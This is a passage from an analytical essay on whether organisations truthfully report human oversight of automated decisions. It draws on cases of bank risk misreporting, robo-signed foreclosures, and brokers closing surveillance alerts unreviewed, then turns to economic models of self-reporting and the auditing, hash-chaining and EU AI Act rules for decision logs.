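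A crisis could cause exceptions even at an honest bank, so the researchers compared each bank with itself over time and controlled for market conditions that affected all the banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, an increase equal to about twice the overall average number of exceptions. Honest modelling mistakes should not become more common just when a bank is short of capital and has most to gain from reporting a low figure.

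Banks in trouble may also have worse models, so Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the five-exception threshold. A bank with four exceptions has a strong reason to avoid a fifth, while a bank that has just had its fifth already faces much of the penalty and has less reason to avoid another. Banks just above the threshold had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as banks just below it. A bank's model is unlikely to become that much worse between the fourth exception and the fifth.

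Banks could understate their risk without inventing a number. *Strategic Risk Modelling by Banks* (Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova, 2026) found that reported risk depended on technical choices the rules left open, such as how many years of past prices to use. Banks with less capital tended to choose less conservative methods. The reported figure could be too low even if each choice was defensible. An employer has similar freedom when it decides what to count as human review of an AI decision.

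A bank's value-at-risk figure is a forecast of its losses, so anyone who knows the bank's daily losses can show when the figure is wrong. An employer's statement that "a manager reviews every rejection" is not a forecast. If the employer said instead that its managers would catch at least 80% of the software's wrong rejections, somebody could test that claim against results, as with the bank's figure.

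### Sworn statements that nobody had checked

Before a US court lets a lender foreclose on a home, an employee of the lender often has to swear in writing that the details of the debt are correct. In 2010 it emerged that employees had been signing these statements in bulk, a practice known as robo-signing. ProPublica collected their testimony.

Jeffrey Stephan, who worked for the lender GMAC, testified that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 foreclosure documents a month, and possibly 10,000. If he did nothing else for 21 eight-hour days a month, he had about 100 seconds per document at 6,000 a month and about one minute at 10,000.

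That is at least 50 times as long as Cigna's doctors spent on each claim, and a quick reader might check a name and a sum against a file in a minute. But Stephan testified that neither he nor his team had verified the information, which the volume alone wouldn't prove. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank testified that she spent no more than 30 seconds on each document and didn't read them all, and Herman John Kennerty of Wells Fargo checked only the dates.

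Some of these employees assumed somebody else had done the checking. Johnson-Seck relied on an outside contractor. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase said she had no personal knowledge of what she signed, but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". A bank can have several people in a process like this without any of them checking the facts, because each relies on the person before them.

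The banks insisted that no wrongful foreclosures had resulted. They may have been right about most of the debts, since a document can be correct even if the person who signed it never read it. But the employees had sworn to something they hadn't checked, so their signatures weren't evidence that the debts were correct. The threat of prosecution for a false oath had evidently not been enough to make them read the documents. The practice came to light when lawyers for homeowners questioned the people who signed. A regulator could question the reviewers of an AI system in the same way, at little expense.

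### Alerts that people closed without looking

US brokers use software that raises an alert when trades look suspicious, and an employee then decides whether to investigate or close the alert. This is very close to human review of an AI's output, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that polices brokers, has punished several firms for reviewing alerts badly.

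The largest case by volume is Velocity Clearing, a New Jersey broker that settled with FINRA and a group of stock exchanges in September 2025 for a total of $1 million. Cboe BYX Exchange's *Disciplinary Decision* (2025), one of the parallel settlements, reports that between December 2019 and June 2023 Velocity's software raised nearly 150,000 alerts about possible market manipulation, such as spoofing (placing orders and cancelling them to mislead others). Employees closed more than 147,000 of these alerts (98%) without any investigation, sometimes thousands in a day, and nobody checked the closed alerts afterwards.

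Velocity replaced the software in July 2023. The new system raised about 15.2 million alerts, and the firm closed nearly all of them without investigation or action. The settlement also reports over 5.2 million unreviewed alerts in early 2025. If all of those were still open, the firm must have closed many of them later that year.

J.P. Morgan Securities agreed to a $3.25 million fine in April 2026 over its supervision of one broker, who had put customers' savings into risky bonds bought partly with borrowed money. According to FINRA's official summary (2026), the firm failed to act reasonably on "thousands of supervisory alerts" about the broker's customers. Nicholson, in *FINRA Fines J.P. Morgan Securities $3.25M Over Supervisory Failures*, reports nearly 10,000 alerts, including more than 2,500 warnings that a customer had too much money in one kind of investment. Supervisors closed many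 of the alerts with standard phrases, without looking at the individual customer.

The daily volumes suggest that the two failures happened for different reasons. These volumes are based on an assumed 21 trading days a month and include Velocity's newer alerts up to the settlement.

| Alerts | Total | Period | Per trading day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity, old software | Nearly 150,000 | December 2019 to June 2023 | About 170 |
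| Velocity, new software | 15.2 million | July 2023 to September 2025 | About 27,000 |
| J.P. Morgan, one broker's customers | Nearly 10,000 | January 2016 to April 2020 | About 9 |

Velocity would have needed more than 50 full-time staff to review the new system's alerts at one minute each, so a small compliance team could not have reviewed them all properly, however diligent it was. At that rate, the old system's alerts would have taken one person about three hours a day. At five minutes each, they would have taken two people most of their working day. But for part of that time, according to Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine*, Velocity had one employee on the task, who also had other duties.

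J.P. Morgan's supervisors presumably watched other brokers too, but nine alerts a day about one broker's customers were not too many to review, and the number was itself a warning. The supervisors seem to have treated each alert as an item to clear, without asking why the same broker kept causing them. When colleagues raised concerns that he was trading without permission, the firm accepted his word that he called customers first.

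The firm also changed the recorded risk tolerance of dozens of his customers from "moderate" to "aggressive" without first asking them. A supervisor who later checked a risky portfolio against the customer's record would have found that they matched.

Velocity "neither admits nor denies" the violations in its settlement, and J.P. Morgan consented to the findings on the same terms. J.P. Morgan declined to comment, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Slams JP Morgan Securities With $3.25M Fine Over Rep's Risky Strategy* (2026). A firm may settle to avoid the cost of a hearing, so these findings deserve less weight than an admission or a judgment after trial. But there is little room for interpretation in how many alerts a firm closed and when, and more in whether a review was "reasonable".

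FINRA learned of the problem at Velocity through its surveillance of trading across several exchanges, and of the one at J.P. Morgan through a customer's claim. Neither discovery came from the firm's own reports. By then J.P. Morgan's customers had suffered steep losses, for which the firm has paid more than $55 million.

### Three more ways for a review to be empty

Some smaller settlements, in which the firms again admitted nothing, describe failures that a count of closed alerts would not reveal. At Great Point Capital, a broker sent customers more than a thousand emails containing misleading or exaggerated statements about investments, and supervisors marked every one "compliant", according to FINRA. A record of that review would have shown a decision on each email and no violations.

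At MCAP, a manager used a colleague's user name and password to file more than 75 regulatory forms. The records made the colleague appear responsible for work the manager had done alone. The firm also let some managers review their own emails.

IFP Securities relied on software to pick out sales of certain funds for review. From November 2022 to November 2025 the software failed to produce any alerts, and the firm had no other check, according to a notice from FINRA. FINRA fined the firm $100,000 (*Disciplinary Actions July 2026*, 2026). During those three years the firm could have truthfully said that its staff reviewed every sale the software flagged, even though it flagged none. Reports of human oversight can mislead in the same way when staff review only what an AI flags and the AI flags too little.

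Like the Cigna case, these settlements don't indicate how common such failures are.

### Certifying the review itself

New York goes further than the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by requiring firms regulated by its Department of Financial Services to certify that their systems for spotting suspicious transactions comply with the department's rules. Robinhood Crypto, a trading platform, certified this for 2019. FX News Group's *Robinhood Crypto fined $30M by NYDFS for Bank Secrecy / AML issues* reports that the department later concluded the certification "should not have been made" because the firm's monitoring had serious flaws and too few resources.

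The head of anti-money-laundering at an affiliated company had acknowledged that Robinhood Crypto was not complying, according to Paul, Weiss' *NY DFS Announces First Crypto Enforcement Action Against Robinhood Crypto*. So someone in the group knew, or later learned, that the certificate was wrong. Robinhood Crypto paid $30 million without admitting the allegations, according to Shearman's *New York Fines Crypto Trading Platform $30M In First-Ever DFS Crypto Settlement* (2022).

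A case against the crypto exchange Coinbase includes a rare measurement of how well people reviewed alerts. By the end of 2021, Coinbase had a backlog of more than 100,000 alerts, and NYDFS's *Coinbase Consent Order* (2023) describes its compliance system as "overwhelmed". According to JD Supra, Coinbase hired more than a thousand contractors to clear the backlog, and an outside audit firm then examined a batch of about 73,000 alerts that three contractors had closed. More than half failed the quality check, and for one contractor, 96% of the sampled alerts failed.

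A failed check means the contractor's review was not good enough, not necessarily that the customer had laundered money. But it does show that a shrinking backlog is poor evidence of good work. A human had closed each alert, so a progress report based on closed alerts would have made it look as though Coinbase was solving its problem.

Coinbase also had evidence that this was untrue. According to Mondaq's *NYDFS Announces $100 Million Settlement With Coinbase for Anti-Money Laundering Compliance Deficiencies*, the regulator complained, among other things, that the company did not tell it about the poor results of a quality check on the contractors' work.

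## When do organisations report truthfully?

Some of the importers, hospitals and banks that misreported their own conduct probably knew they were doing so, and others had never checked. Economists have a simple model of the first group, in which an organisation admits a problem only if it expects to lose no more by admitting it than by keeping quiet.

### The cost of admitting and the risk of lying

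The model builds on an argument the economist Gary Becker made in 1968. Catching every offender is expensive, so a government can save money by catching only some of them and punishing those more heavily. To someone who cares only about the average outcome, a 10% chance of a $1,000 fine is as bad as a 1% chance of a $10,000 fine.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, added the option of confessing. An offender who confesses pays a fixed sum and escapes investigation, while one who stays silent risks the full penalty. Malik (1993) had independently analysed self-reporting of pollution that occurs partly by chance.

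Applied to human oversight, an organisation whose staff do not really review its AI's decisions will admit this only if

$$A \le p \times d \times F$$

where A is the cost of admitting it, p the chance that somebody checks, d the chance that a check exposes the falsehood, and F the penalty for a false report.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company's AI makes 300,000 decisions a year. Reviewing each for five minutes would take 25,000 hours and cost $1.5 million at $60 an hour. If the company admits that nobody reviews the decisions, it has to start reviewing them, so A is $1.5 million. If p is 2% and d is 50%, a false claim has a 1% chance of exposure, and the penalty must exceed $150 million for honesty to be cheaper. The table shows how this figure changes with the quality and number of checks.

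| Chance that a check exposes the falsehood (d) | Penalty needed if p is 2% | Penalty needed if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $750 million | $150 million |
| 50% | $150 million | $30 million |
| 90% | $83 million | $17 million |

Raising the chance that a check exposes a false claim (d) from 10% to 90% reduces the necessary penalty as much as carrying out nine times as many checks. A thorough check that is nine times as likely to expose a false claim as a superficial one is therefore much better value, even if it costs three times as much.

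Better checks matter more because penalties are limited, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest the limit is the offender's wealth. A company worth $40 million can't pay a $150 million penalty, so it has no financial reason to be honest unless its chance of exposure is at least 3.75%. Actual penalties may be far below the limit. Robinhood Crypto paid $30 million after wrongly certifying its monitoring. At a 1% chance of exposure, a penalty of that size has an expected cost of $300,000, a fifth of what real review costs in the example.

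A check can also wrongly accuse an honest company. Kaplow and Shavell show that this weakens the incentive to behave well, because a company that does so can still be penalised. If a check wrongly penalises 10% of the companies that do review their decisions, reviewing lowers a company's chance of a penalty from 50% to 10% rather than to zero. The penalty needed to make real review cheaper than a false claim then rises from $150 million to $187.5 million.

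### Making it cheaper to admit

A regulator can also lower A. Kaplow and Shavell propose charging offenders who confess no more than the penalty they could expect if they kept quiet. In their model, every offender then confesses, and the regulator saves the cost of investigating them. Nobody behaves worse, because the average penalty for breaking the rule stays the same.

Honest reporting does not by itself produce human oversight, although it does tell the public when there is none. With a penalty of $30 million and a 1% chance of exposure, the company in the example would confess if confessing cost $300,000 or less. It could then truthfully report that nobody reviews its decisions, pay the $300,000 and still save $1.2 million a year on reviewers.

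Many organisations can already admit fairly cheaply that their decisions are automated, because British law allows most solely automated decisions if the people affected can get a human review. If 1% of them asked for a review and each took an hour, the company would spend $180,000 a year, and a penalty of $18 million would be enough to make honest reporting cheaper than false reporting. Where the law forbids the automated decision altogether, a company that admits to it must spend the full $1.5 million or lose the system.

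In Kaplow and Shavell's optimal scheme, the regulator most often examines those who report no violation and never examines those who admit the most serious ones. Suppose a regulator can afford 20 checks a year among 1,000 companies, and 300 of them admit that their decisions are fully automated. If it checks only the other 700, their chance of a check rises from 2% to almost 3% at no extra cost. Companies that admit to something less serious, such as reviewing only a sample of decisions, would still need some checks, because a partial confession can hide a larger problem.

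### Companies mostly admit small things

The EPA's Audit Policy, introduced in 1995, is a scheme of this kind. It waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through systematic self-checks, reports it within 21 days and normally corrects it within 60. The company must still pay back any money it saved by breaking the rule.

The economist Sarah Stafford predicted in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?* (2005) that the policy would do little about deliberate violations. A company that breaks a rule to save money would have to pay to fix the violation as soon as it confessed, and a company willing to pay that would probably have complied in the first place. A company that skips human review to save on staff has the same reason not to confess.

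The early record fits this prediction. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed under the policy between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations but only 17.0% of the others. The disclosed violations also appear to have been less serious, judging by the fines the EPA would normally have imposed.

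A few companies may have strongly influenced the 91.5% figure. The telecoms company GTE disclosed 511 failures to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid, and ten other telecoms companies disclosed 1,300 violations, also mostly of reporting rules. If all of these are in the data, one industry accounts for more than half of the disclosures. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm or were found through legally required monitoring, which probably leaves out many illegal emissions. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what companies disclosed under this policy than of everything they would be willing to admit.

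A company that volunteers small faults to a regulator may still have large ones that it does not report. An employer might readily report that a privacy notice was out of date or that some records lacked a manager's name, since correcting either costs little. It might be less willing to admit that managers never open the lowest-scoring job applications, since fixing that could mean hiring more managers.

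### What a confession predicts

A disclosure may still reveal something about the organisation that makes it. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, studied whether facilities that disclosed violations under the Audit Policy later polluted less. They matched each with facilities in the same industry that had disclosed nothing but had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in the previous two years. They then compared the two groups' abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as spills and leaks from tanks, over a period of up to five years.

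After disclosing, facilities had 20% fewer such releases than expected from the comparison group. The reduction was 23% among facilities with no recent recorded violations or enforcement actions, and a statistically insignificant 7% among those with worse records. Toffel and Short conclude that voluntary disclosure is a reliable sign of future conduct only for facilities with clean records.

The evidence for that conclusion is not very strong, though the conclusion is plausible. The difference between the two groups narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.06), so facilities with poor records may also have improved somewhat. Companies also report their own toxic releases to the EPA each year, so a facility could appear to improve by recording fewer of its spills. Inspectors had less chance of noticing this, because they visited the clean-record facilities 23% less often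 after disclosure. In a later version of the work, Toffel and Short (2011) report that disclosers also improved their compliance with regulations, and conclude that the lighter scrutiny was justified.

Toffel and Short use signalling theory to explain the value of disclosure. A statement distinguishes good companies from bad ones only if it is too risky for bad companies to make. Confessing to a violation is risky, and a former EPA lawyer told them that the agency tended to treat such confessions as a "red flag". By contrast, any company can write "a human reviews every decision" on its website without taking that risk. An employer that voluntarily reports that its managers skipped 600 applications last year gives better evidence that it monitors its managers than one that reports no problems.

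### When promises lead to action

Companies that disclosed violations under the Audit Policy also promised to keep checking themselves. The Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else* describes a study by Short and Toffel (2010) of when such promises were more than symbolic. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act to test whether those that had committed to police themselves improved their compliance.

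Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor record. In the Review's summary, regulators' monitoring mattered more than their threats.

This fits poorly with the model, in which doubling the chance of a check has the same effect as doubling the penalty. One explanation is that a company that promises reform under threat mainly wants the threat to go away. Salzman, a law professor at Duke University, told the Review that senior managers are more likely to support self-policing that comes "organically", though he said there was plenty of evidence that large penalties improve compliance. Another possible explanation is that regulators threaten the facilities least likely to reform. Short and Toffel did not assign threats at random, so their study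 can't fully separate these explanations.

The finding about inspections fits the model if p is the organisation's own estimate of the chance of being checked. Telle's Norwegian importers could ignore a letter announcing more audits, but regular visits to a company and its competitors are harder to ignore.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats A and F as sums of money, but both also include damage to an organisation's reputation. The risk of a scandal raises F, and people other than the regulator can cause one. Short told the Review that activists offer "another source of surveillance". But bad publicity also raises A. A hospital that admits nobody checks its software may lose patients to one that says nothing. In finance, companies that had admitted weak controls were more likely to be sued when their accounts proved wrong, so candour can increase the penalty it is supposed to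 avoid.

Some people also tell the truth when lying would pay. If m is the amount that an organisation would give up to avoid making a false statement, it admits the problem when

$$A \le p \times d \times F + m$$

In the example, m would have to be at least $1.2 million if the penalty were $30 million and the chance of exposure were 1%. An individual doctor or lawyer might refuse to sign a false statement however much the company would save, because of professional ethics or the risk to their licence. But Cigna's medical directors were licensed doctors, and some of them signed denials in batches.

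Ignorance is a bigger problem for the model. Kaplow and Shavell assume that offenders know what they have done, but many hospital staff seem to sincerely misjudge how often they wash their hands. An organisation has to spend money to find out whether its reviewers do their job. Pfaff and Sanchirico explain that it may prefer not to, because an employee could leak the findings of an internal audit or a court could order the company to hand them over.

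Stafford includes the decision to investigate in her model. Let k be the cost of an internal audit and q the chance that it finds a problem. If the company would be punished equally for a false report it did not know about, an audit followed by an honest report is worthwhile only if

$$F \ge \frac{A + k/q}{p \times d}$$

Suppose the audit costs $50,000. The penalty needed rises from $150 million to $160 million if the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its reviewers are not doing their job, and to $200 million if it thinks the chance is 10%. A company that trusts its reviewers therefore has less reason to check on them, even if the trust is misplaced. In practice the incentive is probably even weaker, because courts and regulators often punish a false statement less if the company didn't know it was false.

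Vague wording reduces the chance of exposure. A company that claims only "human oversight" can tell an inspector that it meant a click on "approve". It may even believe this, and so have nothing to admit. A company that claims its managers open every application before rejecting it has much less room for this defence.

### Why AI oversight invites over-claiming

Several features of AI oversight make a false claim more tempting than in the example of a factory's emissions. Each additional decision adds to the cost of real review, but not to the cost of claiming that review took place. Review also costs more per corrected error as the AI improves. If reviewers catch half of the AI's errors, the company pays $1,000 for each one they correct when the AI is wrong in 1% of the 300,000 cases, and $10,000 when it is wrong in 0.1%. Managers will increasingly see review as a waste of money, even where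 the law still requires it.

Organisations are also unlikely to be checked. A rejected applicant usually sees only the rejection and can't tell whether a manager read the application, so few will have grounds to complain. Regulators can't yet fine a company for breaching the EU AI Act's duties on human oversight, though data protection law already applies. A false claim of human oversight can also let a company avoid the rules on solely automated decisions, saving it legal costs as well as reviewers' wages.

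Other factors encourage organisations to report truthfully. Reviewers know whether they read the cases, and any of them could tell a journalist or regulator. If 50 managers sign off an AI's rejections and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 5%, more than double the 2% chance of an official check in the example. The risk of exposure is also greater if the company keeps detailed records of its reviewers' work, as Cigna did.

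Organisations also have less reason to lie when admitting the truth has few consequences. That may help explain why many recruiters told Zinc, a background-checking company, that they fully automated rejections, while most employers that spoke to the ICO, a regulator, thought they did not. But the two groups may have used different software.

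## What can decision logs prove?

The most direct evidence of reviewers' work is the decision log, in which the system records what the AI proposed for each decision, who reviewed it, when, and what the reviewer decided.

### What a log has to record

Suppose an employer's software recommends rejecting a job applicant and a manager called J. Smith agrees. The table shows two invented log entries for this decision.

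| Field | Short entry | Full entry |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Application 4821 | Application 4821 |
| AI's proposal | | Reject, score 41 out of 100 |
| Model version | | 3.2 |
| Shown to the reviewer | | Score; CV opened; written answers not opened |
| Reviewer | J. Smith | J. Smith, password and phone code, may override |
| Case opened | | 10:36:05 |
| Case closed | 10:41:50 | 10:41:50 |
| Decision | Approved | Rejected, proposal unchanged |
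| Reason | | CV lists no forklift licence, which the job requires |
| Applicant told | | 16:00:00 |

The short entry proves only that somebody using Smith's account clicked "approve" at 10:41:50. That person might have been a colleague with Smith's password, as happened at the broker MCAP. The entry also doesn't show whether they opened the application or what the software had proposed.

The full entry is much better evidence. Smith had the CV available and almost six minutes to read it, and gave a reason that could not have come from the score alone. A stock phrase such as "not suitable" would have been much weaker evidence. The entry also shows that Smith never opened the written answers. It still can't prove that Smith thought about the application, because a CV can be open on a screen while the manager is on the phone.

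The last field matters because a review can come too late. If the rejection email had gone out at 10:30, Smith could not have changed anything. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that a log can't establish that a person was able to intervene if it records only what happened, when, and whether it was permitted. In Janssen's view, it must also record that the person had the authority and enough time to act. Janssen proposes an experiment in which experts would use three kinds of record to try to answer questions such as whether a person could have intervened, but has not reported results.

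An organisation has to record some of these facts at the time. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission forum, Royce Priem points out that nobody can later reconstruct what a doctor saw on the screen, or whether the doctor could still intervene, unless a system recorded it. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for language models and found that researchers too tend to mention human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority.

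### How to audit a log

An auditor should first check that the log is complete, which requires a count from outside the reviewing system, such as letters sent or payments refused. Suppose the log contains 9,400 rejections, 8,930 of them (95%) with a full record of review, but a mailing company sent 10,000 rejection letters. The true share of rejections that managers reviewed is then between 89.3%, if they reviewed none of the missing 600, and 95.3%, if they reviewed all of them. The lower figure is more likely, because software that rejects people without involving a manager may also bypass the manager's log.

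The auditor should match individual cases, since 600 omissions and 600 duplicates would leave the total unchanged. Letters are also a poor check if the employer never writes to some unsuccessful applicants. It is safer to start from the applications received and account for every one.

The next step is to test whether anyone has altered the log. The auditor can find out who has permission to edit it, compare it with old backups and examine the file's metadata, which may show when somebody last changed it.

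The auditor, not the company, should then draw a random sample. If 5% of the entries are false, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, although the auditor still has to recognise it. The ICO's case study suggests sampling low-scoring applicants separately, because managers are most likely to skip them.

Finally, the auditor reconstructs each sampled case by retrieving the application, running the same version of the software on it, viewing what the reviewer saw and comparing the stated reason with the file. Staff rosters can show whether Smith was at work, and email records can show when the applicant heard. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding breaches of the EU's AI Act, lists logs without a link to the system's version as a gap, because nobody can reproduce the AI's output from them.

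A decision is harder to reconstruct when several AI agents contribute to it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that no single log then captures the whole decision, so the auditor has to piece it together from several. If the auditor can't do so, they should record the case as unproven, because missing evidence doesn't show that nobody reviewed the decision.

### Sealing a log with a hash chain

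A hash chain makes later changes to a log easy to detect. It uses a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always gives the same code, and changing even a comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, finding a second text that gives the same code is impractical.

The system calculates each entry's code from its text and the code before it:

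$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here eᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous code, H is the hash function, and the two vertical lines mean joining the two pieces of text. The codes in this example are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Text | Previous code | New code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case 101, approved, Smith, 10:02 | 0000 | 7f3a |
| 2 | Case 102, approved, Smith, 10:09 | 7f3a | c81e |
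| 3 | Case 103, overridden, Jones, 10:15 | c81e | 25d9 |

Suppose the company later changes entry 2 from "approved" to "overridden" to make Smith look more critical. The code for entry 2 then changes from c81e to, say, 904b. The code for entry 3 was calculated from c81e, so it no longer matches, and the company must recalculate every code from there to the end of the log.

A company that changes a log entry can recalculate the chain of codes in moments, so a chain that it keeps to itself proves little. The company also has to give the latest code to an outsider, such as a regulator, at regular intervals. An auditor can then recalculate the chain and compare the result with the outsider's copy. If the company hands over a code every midnight, it can still rewrite the current day's entries without detection, but not those of earlier days.

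A hash chain shows only that the log entries haven't changed since the company handed over the hash code. If a reviewer approves a rejection without opening the application, the system protects that misleading entry as securely as an accurate one. The chain also can't reveal a decision that the system never logged. *Right to History* (2026) calls for a complete and tamper-evident record of everything an AI agent does on its user's computer, but a hash chain alone can't guarantee that the record is complete.

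### The compliance officer who clicked "Reviewed"

A disciplinary case against a US compliance officer shows how useful a log is as evidence when staff can't alter it. FINRA's *Department of Enforcement v. Jose L. Centeno* (2024) concerns an employee of the broker Canaccord Genuity who had to review five daily reports of trades that software had flagged as possible violations. FINRA's enforcement staff accused him of falsely marking 383 reports as reviewed between January 2019 and September 2021. They did not charge him with failing to review the reports, although the panel found that he had neglected them for weeks and months at a time.

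Canaccord kept four of the five kinds of report on eQube, a platform run by another company. Centeno had to log in with his own password, open a report and click a button labelled "Reviewed". The platform recorded the time of every action, and no user could alter the record.

| Report | What it flagged or checked | Falsely marked | Trades in them | Average time per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wash Sales | Trades with no apparent change of owner | 60 | 113,174 | 8–18 seconds |
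| Marking-the-Open | Possible price manipulation at the market's opening | 72 | 28,528 | 15–45 seconds |
| FID4025 | Whether staff had recorded certain trades correctly | 53 | 1,717 | 18–42 seconds |
| FID5023 | Trades outside the best quoted prices | 61 | 1,017 | 14 seconds to 13 minutes |
| Low Volume | Trades in rarely traded shares | 137 | Not stated | None recorded |

The panel put the total at "over 85,000" trades, but it seems to have added up the Wash Sales figures wrongly. Its rows add up to 113,174, not the 55,340 it states, so the total is more than 144,000.

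On 6 May 2019 Centeno marked 25 Wash Sales reports, containing 46,024 trades, as reviewed. Judging by the averages, this took him about five minutes. Reviewing the trades at one second each would have taken nearly 13 hours. He admitted at the hearing that he had not reviewed any of the 60 Wash Sales reports.

The times in the log could rule out a review on 6 May 2019, but for some later entries they could not show whether a review had taken place. On 20 September 2021, after his supervisors had asked about his work, Centeno marked 27 FID5023 reports and spent an average of 13 minutes on each. That allowed about 36 seconds for each trade, which could have been enough for a real review, but he admitted that he had not reviewed these reports either.

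The fifth report shows how someone can falsify review records when the log is not secure. From June 2019, Canaccord's staff used a shared spreadsheet to record their reviews of the Low Volume report, but it had no column for this report until Centeno added one in September 2021. He then put his initials against 137 reports from 2020, chosen at random, to support his claim that he had reviewed them "sporadically". The file's metadata showed when he did this. He said that he had wanted to save his job, but also suggested that a colleague might have entered some of the initials. He had no evidence for this, but it was possible because the spreadsheet was shared.

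Centeno argued that he had received no training and that nobody could have reviewed so many trades. The panel replied that the workload made it less likely that he had done the reviews. It needed to find only that the allegations were more likely true than not. In August 2024, it suspended him for 12 months and fined him $10,000.

Canaccord could have discovered the problem much sooner with a simple count. Of the 3,063 reports assigned to Centeno since 2017, he had marked only 979 as reviewed, all on just 60 days. By his account, years passed before anyone at the firm questioned him.

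The failures went well beyond one employee. In March 2026 the SEC fined Canaccord $20 million. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Canaccord Genuity LLC* (2026), several employees falsified records of reviews, and the firm gave FINRA some of those records when it inquired. The reports also often left out large parts of the firm's trading, so even a complete log of reviews would have missed those trades. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime agency, imposed a separate $80 million penalty and described the firm's reviewers as too few, inexperienced, poorly trained and overwhelmed.

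### What European law requires

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these logs must help identify risks and monitor the system once it is in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

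Article 12 of the EU AI Act doesn't expressly require logs from software that sorts CVs or scores borrowers to name a reviewer. *ComplianceAtlas* goes further than the text by treating the operator's identity as a mandatory field for high-risk systems in general. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI make decisions together, logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough to comply, and that logs should also record when oversight took place and who made the final decision. Those details would make logs far more useful to an auditor, but a company could reasonably read Article 12 more narrowly. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record.

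The Act doesn't require a hash chain either. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Act prescribes outcomes, such as traceability, and leaves the technical design open. Keeping a log doesn't satisfy the separate duty of human oversight in Article 14, as *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out. The logging and oversight duties start on the same dates, in December 2027 at the earliest.

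Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces Article 19, which requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, such as employers. Both articles require a period suited to the system's purpose, which may be longer, but other laws, especially on data protection, can set a different one.

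Six months is probably too short a time to keep logs for checking human review. Centeno made more than half of his false marks in 2019, and FINRA didn't file its complaint until October 2023. If Canaccord had deleted its logs after six months, the best evidence would have been gone by then. According to *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026), the Act requires companies to keep a system's technical documentation twenty times as long as its logs. Once the logs are deleted, an investigator might still be able to learn how the system worked, but not what its reviewers did.

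The EU AI Act explicitly gives regulators access to only some decision logs. Article 21 lets an authority that gives reasons demand the logs controlled by a provider, the software's maker. But the employer using the software (the deployer) may hold the record of who reviewed each case. Article 26 requires deployers to cooperate with authorities but doesn't mention access to logs. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities, which enforce the Act, full access to providers' documentation and training data, but doesn't mention logs either. Their general powers of investigation probably cover logs too.

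None of these articles gives a rejected applicant the right to see the log. The applicant can request their own personal data under the GDPR, and that data may include parts of the log.

### Can a company's own log be trusted?

The company being audited usually writes the log and could falsify it. But faking a full entry takes more work than claiming on a website that a manager reviews every job application. A fake entry has to fit the staff roster, the record of phone codes, the contents of the CV and the time of the rejection email. A language model could write thousands of plausible reasons overnight, but if a regulator already holds a code for each day's entries, the company can't add them later. It would have to fabricate entries every day, probably with the knowledge of several employees.

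Keeping the log on another company's system also helps, as it did with eQube, and so does questioning the reviewers. Entries that make the company look bad deserve more trust than favourable ones, because the company has no obvious reason to invent evidence against itself.

A company might respond by recording as little as possible, which would benefit it if regulators punished what logs show but ignored missing logs. A regulator can remove this advantage by requiring the company to prove its claim of human review and treating every unproven case as unreviewed.

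### The burden on staff and privacy

Most of the fields take up none of the reviewers' time, because software can automatically record the model version, the pages opened and the times. Reviewers do have to type their reasons, which makes a five-minute review about 7% longer if each reason takes 20 seconds.

Requiring a reason only when a reviewer overrides the AI may save a company money, but it makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, which gives busy reviewers an incentive to approve the AI's proposals. Asking for reasons in a random sample of all cases would also cost less than asking every time, and it wouldn't discourage overrides as long as reviewers learn which cases are in the sample only after they have decided.

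Detailed logs also expose personal data about applicants and patients, and let employers monitor reviewers minute by minute. Organisations can reduce the first risk by linking to a CV instead of copying it into the log, and by limiting who can open the log. To protect reviewers, they can leave out individual keystrokes, because testing a claim that someone reviewed a case requires the times and the pages opened, but not that level of detail.

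Removing an old entry would break a hash chain, but a company can still meet its duty to delete personal data by storing that data separately and putting only its hash in the chain. The hash is calculated with a random number so that nobody can guess the data from it. When the company deletes the data and the random number, the chain still works.

An employer could therefore delete CVs after a few months and keep the times, the reviewers' names and the decisions for several years. An auditor three years later could still check whether a manager had opened each application, but not whether the manager's reasons matched the CV.

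## What do reviewers' speed and overrides reveal?

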